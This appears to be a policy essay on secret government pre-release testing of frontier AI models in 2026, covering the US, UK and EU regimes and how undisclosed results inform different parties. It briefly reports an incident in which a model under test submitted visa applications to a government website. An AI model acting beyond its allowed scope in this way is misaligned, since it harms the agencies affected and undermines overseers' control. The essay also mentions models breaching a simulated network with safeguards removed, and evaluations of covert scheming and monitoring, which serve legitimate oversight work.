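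Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who were briefed on those meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models (those whose weights the developer does not release) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't define "state of the art" or "national security risk". During the 30 days, the developer must limit its own employees' access, keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration review the model, and have encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. Submitting a model this late makes it more likely that the public gets the version that was tested, but leaves little time to fix a serious fault.

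Even less is known about the results. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* notes that neither the government nor the companies have to publish them, or even disclose that a review took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered in September that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and that the process had been "productive". The public therefore knows that officials reviewed Astra, but not what they found.

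The government used to publish some of its tests. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that by May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small unit in the Commerce Department, had completed more than 40 assessments and had agreements with five developers to test models before release. In June, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cited a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told the unit to pause its public reports while the administration carried out the new order.

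The pause was still in effect in November, when the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* found that the unit had been renamed, had no permanent leader and was reporting informally to a White House office. Critics told the news agency that the White House might alter or mute the unit's findings, while others thought the closer relationship could bring it more money. The unit's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

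### The case for secrecy and the case against

The White House did not respond when the news site Semafor asked why it was keeping the framework private. The usual reasons for withholding test questions also apply to hacking tests. A developer that wanted to avoid review might also keep its model's score just below a published threshold.

Officials' reported reason for keeping new models from British testers was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners (Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026)). If a model can find holes in government software, each extra organization that has it before the holes are patched adds some risk of theft or misuse. That risk is a good reason to delay sharing the model, but a much weaker reason to hide the rules for reviewing it.

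Londoño (2026) makes a similar distinction in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He accepts that the government should withhold details that could help an attacker, but sees no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging it. Unless these are public, outsiders can't rule out that a company got approval through political connections, or that officials blocked a model for political reasons. Londoño also asks whether a developer that made a false safety claim would still be liable for the damage if the government had approved its model.

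Other critics worry about competition. A coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants the framework published. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials largely left developers of open-source models out of the preview. According to Semafor, companies that weren't briefed may decline a review because they know too little about it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". His description goes further than the order, which is explicitly voluntary, but a company that depends on government goodwill may not feel free to refuse.

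The leaked definition supports Londoño, because knowing that the framework covers leading closed models doesn't help anyone break into a computer. The definition is also so vague that the companies may not agree on what it means. One source told Axios that the government was in effect assuming developers would know a frontier model when they made one. The companies that read the framework together know that the others read it too, but if two of them remember a condition differently, neither has a copy to check.

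### What a release reveals after a secret review

A developer's decision to release a model may give the public some information about the model's result on a secret government test. Suppose the test is as good as the one in the running example, where 95% of models with the safety property pass and 20% of models without it also pass. The public knows that a developer submitted a model and later released it, but doesn't know the test result.

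If developers always hold back a model that fails, every released model must have passed. The probability that it has the property rises from 0.5 to 0.83, just as it would after a published pass. But if half of the models that fail reach the market anyway, 97.5% of models with the property get released and 60% of those without it:

P(property | submitted and released) = 0.975 / (0.975 + 0.60) ≈ 0.62

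The probability stays at 0.8 or above only if no more than about 5% of failing models reach the market. So if a government named the models it had reviewed and could reliably stop the ones that failed, it could keep its results secret and still give the public nearly as much information as a published pass. The American framework doesn't name the models or provide a reliable way to stop failing ones. The public would also need some idea of how good the test was, but the benchmark is classified.

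### Britain's access in 2026

UK AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model, so it relies on voluntary agreements with developers. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without letting AISI test it first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that American bodies got access, and that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote in a letter to a parliamentary committee chair that, according to Anthropic, no organization outside the United States had the model.

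De Zoete's letter contained no test result, but it helped readers interpret AISI's silence. Without the letter, someone who knew that AISI usually tested Anthropic's models might have assumed that AISI had tested Mythos 5.1 and found nothing alarming.

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had reviewed them. A senior US official told Politico that this "has been our policy with every new frontier model". Yet AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release earlier that month. This is consistent with the official's statement if American authorities reviewed Astra first and finished early enough for AISI to test it before release.

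The executive order already puts the American government ahead of "other trusted partners", so the request may simply have applied that rule to Britain. But after the Mythos 5.1 decision, some British officials told the Financial Times that American technology companies were becoming more protectionist.

The White House soon changed course. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give AISI early access without upsetting the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). That month Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models. He named Google's Gemini 4 Argon but not the others, according to the Indian Express, so the public couldn't tell whether they included Mythos 5.1 or Opus 5.5. Narayan conceded that a country relying on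 someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The running example gives some idea of how much a missing second test could matter. Suppose half of 1,000 models have the safety property, and the American and British tests each have the usual pass rates and make independent errors. The American test wrongly passes 100 of the 500 models without the property. A British test before release would fail 80 of those 100, but it would also fail about 24 of the 475 models with the property that had passed the American test.

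If Britain can test only after release, those 80 unsafe models are already in use when it finds them. It would probably find fewer than 80, because two institutes that use similar methods will miss some of the same faults. If a model failed the British test before release, that would help only if the developer or the American government acted on the result.

### The European Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the broad category that includes chatbots and coding assistants, so it doesn't have to rely on developers' voluntary cooperation. It can demand documents and information from a developer. If these aren't enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access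 through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market. A developer that refuses access can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most powerful models must also report serious incidents to regulators.

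These powers let the Commission learn things the public may never see, because it must protect trade secrets and other confidential information. They apply to models on the European market, so a model that a developer gives only to selected American partners may fall outside them. The Commission can ask a developer what outside tests found, but classification could prevent the developer from handing over the results of an American test.

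### Who knows what about one model

Suppose a developer is about to sell a closed American model in Europe. The US government has tested the model in secret, and the UK institute hasn't had access to it. The developer's published safety report mentions neither fact.

| Party | What it can know about the model | What it can know about the others' knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own results, and whatever American officials share of theirs | That the US government has tested the model and the UK institute hasn't, and what the developer has told the Commission |
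| US government | Its classified results, and what the developer discloses | What it has told the developer, but not necessarily what the Commission has learned |
| UK institute | The published report, and anything others choose to share | That it has no result of its own. It may suspect an American test but not know the outcome |
| European Commission | The developer's reports to it, and what it obtains by using its powers | What the developer says about outside tests, but not the American result unless someone can share it |
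| Rival developers | The published report, and their own tests once the model is on sale | How the American framework works if they attended the briefing, but not whether this model went through it |
| The public | The published report and press coverage | Very little, since nobody has to disclose the review |

If the developer announced that it had submitted the model, the last column would change for everyone, but the middle column would hardly change. Altman's statement about Astra had this effect.

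AISI's published findings on Astra gave everyone the same evidence about the two models tested. On 1 December 2026 the institute announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both broken into "Zero Energy", its hardest simulated company network. It had expected the test to stay difficult for some time, but the models solved it on first use. RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026), a Swiss news report, adds that both models carried out original, experimental security research on their own, which the institute had never seen before. According to the report, the network had no human defenders, and the testers had removed the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks.

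A rival developer, the Commission and an ordinary reader could all learn this at the same time, and each could expect the others to know it. OpenAI could respond to the same facts, and it pointed out that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini*, a Turkish report.

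AISI published its findings on GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks after the model went on sale. It had already briefed the prime minister, Andy Burnham, ahead of his speech the day before publication. Early private access and later publication can therefore work together, though customers had to choose whether to use the model before they could read the findings.

### Decisions that need only a private result

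Usually, only the person responsible for a fault needs to know about it for it to be fixed. In October Anthropic told the US State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. The department could check its systems without waiting for the news to become public, and an official said that none of the applications had been processed and no systems had been compromised (Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). But other agencies with similar forms might have benefited from a warning, and private notice to one department doesn't reach them.

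A private result can also be enough to stop a release. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests and didn't need to know what others thought of the model. The Commission can restrict a model in Europe on confidential evidence. American officials under the voluntary framework have to persuade the developer, but no one else has to be involved.

Warnings to people who might be attacked have to be public, because nobody has a list of them all. After AISI's December findings, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organizations to reassess their defences urgently and disconnect any system that didn't need the internet. It added that cyber risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date. An organization can follow this advice without knowing whether anyone else has read it, so the announcement needed to reach many people but didn't need to create common knowledge.

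Companies may be more candid in their reports to the government if those reports stay private, or at least aren't published immediately. In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI policy, declared that developers must notify the government of security incidents and fix them, but it announced no penalties. According to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk, relaying Bloomberg, officials on the task force recommended in November that agencies limit companies' legal liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, so that fear of punishment wouldn't discourage reporting. But if nothing is ever published, outsiders can't tell whether companies are reporting anything.

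### Common thresholds and recognition between countries

Some decisions depend on what others know. In coordinated pausing, for example, a developer may be willing to hold back a model above some threshold only if its rivals will do the same. The NSA can tell a developer that its model is covered without revealing the threshold or whether a rival's model is above it. That is enough to arrange a review, but the developer can't predict whether its rival will hold back.

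Officials could solve this for the participating companies by giving them all a copy of the threshold at one meeting, but uninvited developers and foreign governments would still have to guess. Officials could inform them without revealing the test by publishing a general description of the threshold, such as the kind of attack a covered model can complete.

Recognizing another country's test means letting its result replace one's own. Suppose British officials learn that a model passed the American test, but don't know how good the test is. They think it equally likely that 20% or 60% of models without the safety property would pass. The average is 40%, so

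P(property | American pass) = 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.40) ≈ 0.70

With a threshold of 0.8, Britain would reject the pass, although American officials who know that the true figure is 20% put the probability at 0.83. If they could convince British officials that the 20% figure is correct, both governments would reach the same conclusion. They could share the evidence through a classified channel, because only the two governments have to judge the test.

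Developers would also need to know that Britain accepts an American pass, or they might prepare for a second test anyway. Britain could announce its acceptance without publishing anything about the test. If many countries were to recognize the test, a joint meeting or a published account of its reliability would work better than private exchanges between pairs of governments.

### Between full secrecy and full publication

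Governments and developers can publish some of a test's results and restrict the rest. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, has suggested three reporting tiers, so that sensitive details can go to a smaller audience than general findings. This can keep an attack method from criminals while letting specialists check the result. But a specialist who receives a confidential report may not know who else has it. If the report listed its recipients, they could discuss it and, if necessary, act together.

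*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* includes an option that lets a developer block publication of the evaluator's findings but makes the engagement public. This is better than complete secrecy because readers know there are findings to ask about, and can be as suspicious of a blocked finding as of a redacted one.

In November 2026 OpenAI signed more open agreements with four outside organizations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the organizations may get access to saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment requires. They can also talk to the staff responsible for the work.

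- Apollo Research will examine whether selected models, some unreleased, could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will carry out separate assessments of alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training.
- Goodfire will analyze models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, but it will also publish what it discovers.

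These evaluators can follow a model through its development, so they may learn more about why it misbehaves than the American government, which has encouraged companies to submit nearly finished models for a review of up to 30 days. But they can't require OpenAI to change anything, and how much readers can trust their reports will depend partly on who is allowed to remove findings. METR needed OpenAI's approval for its earlier post about GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI could have blocked some of its conclusions. A report would be more useful if it listed the access the evaluators had asked for and been refused and, as far as security allowed, described any findings they had to leave out.

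OpenAI presents the agreements partly as a way to meet its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six large technology companies voluntarily signed in September. On 3 December the administration met the signatories to set dates. The companies agreed to hire external auditors to monitor model safety by the end of the year, and to aim to have an independent committee of each company's board review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

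None of the milestones that Reuters lists requires a company to publish its auditor's findings. The companies promised to have "minimum internal standards" for their controls by 31 January. Unless they agree on those standards or publish them, two auditors could check very different things and each report that a company had met its minimum standards. The government could still change this. The Super Intelligence Force's recommendations on overseeing AI are due about 1 February, 120 days after Trump set it up, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*.
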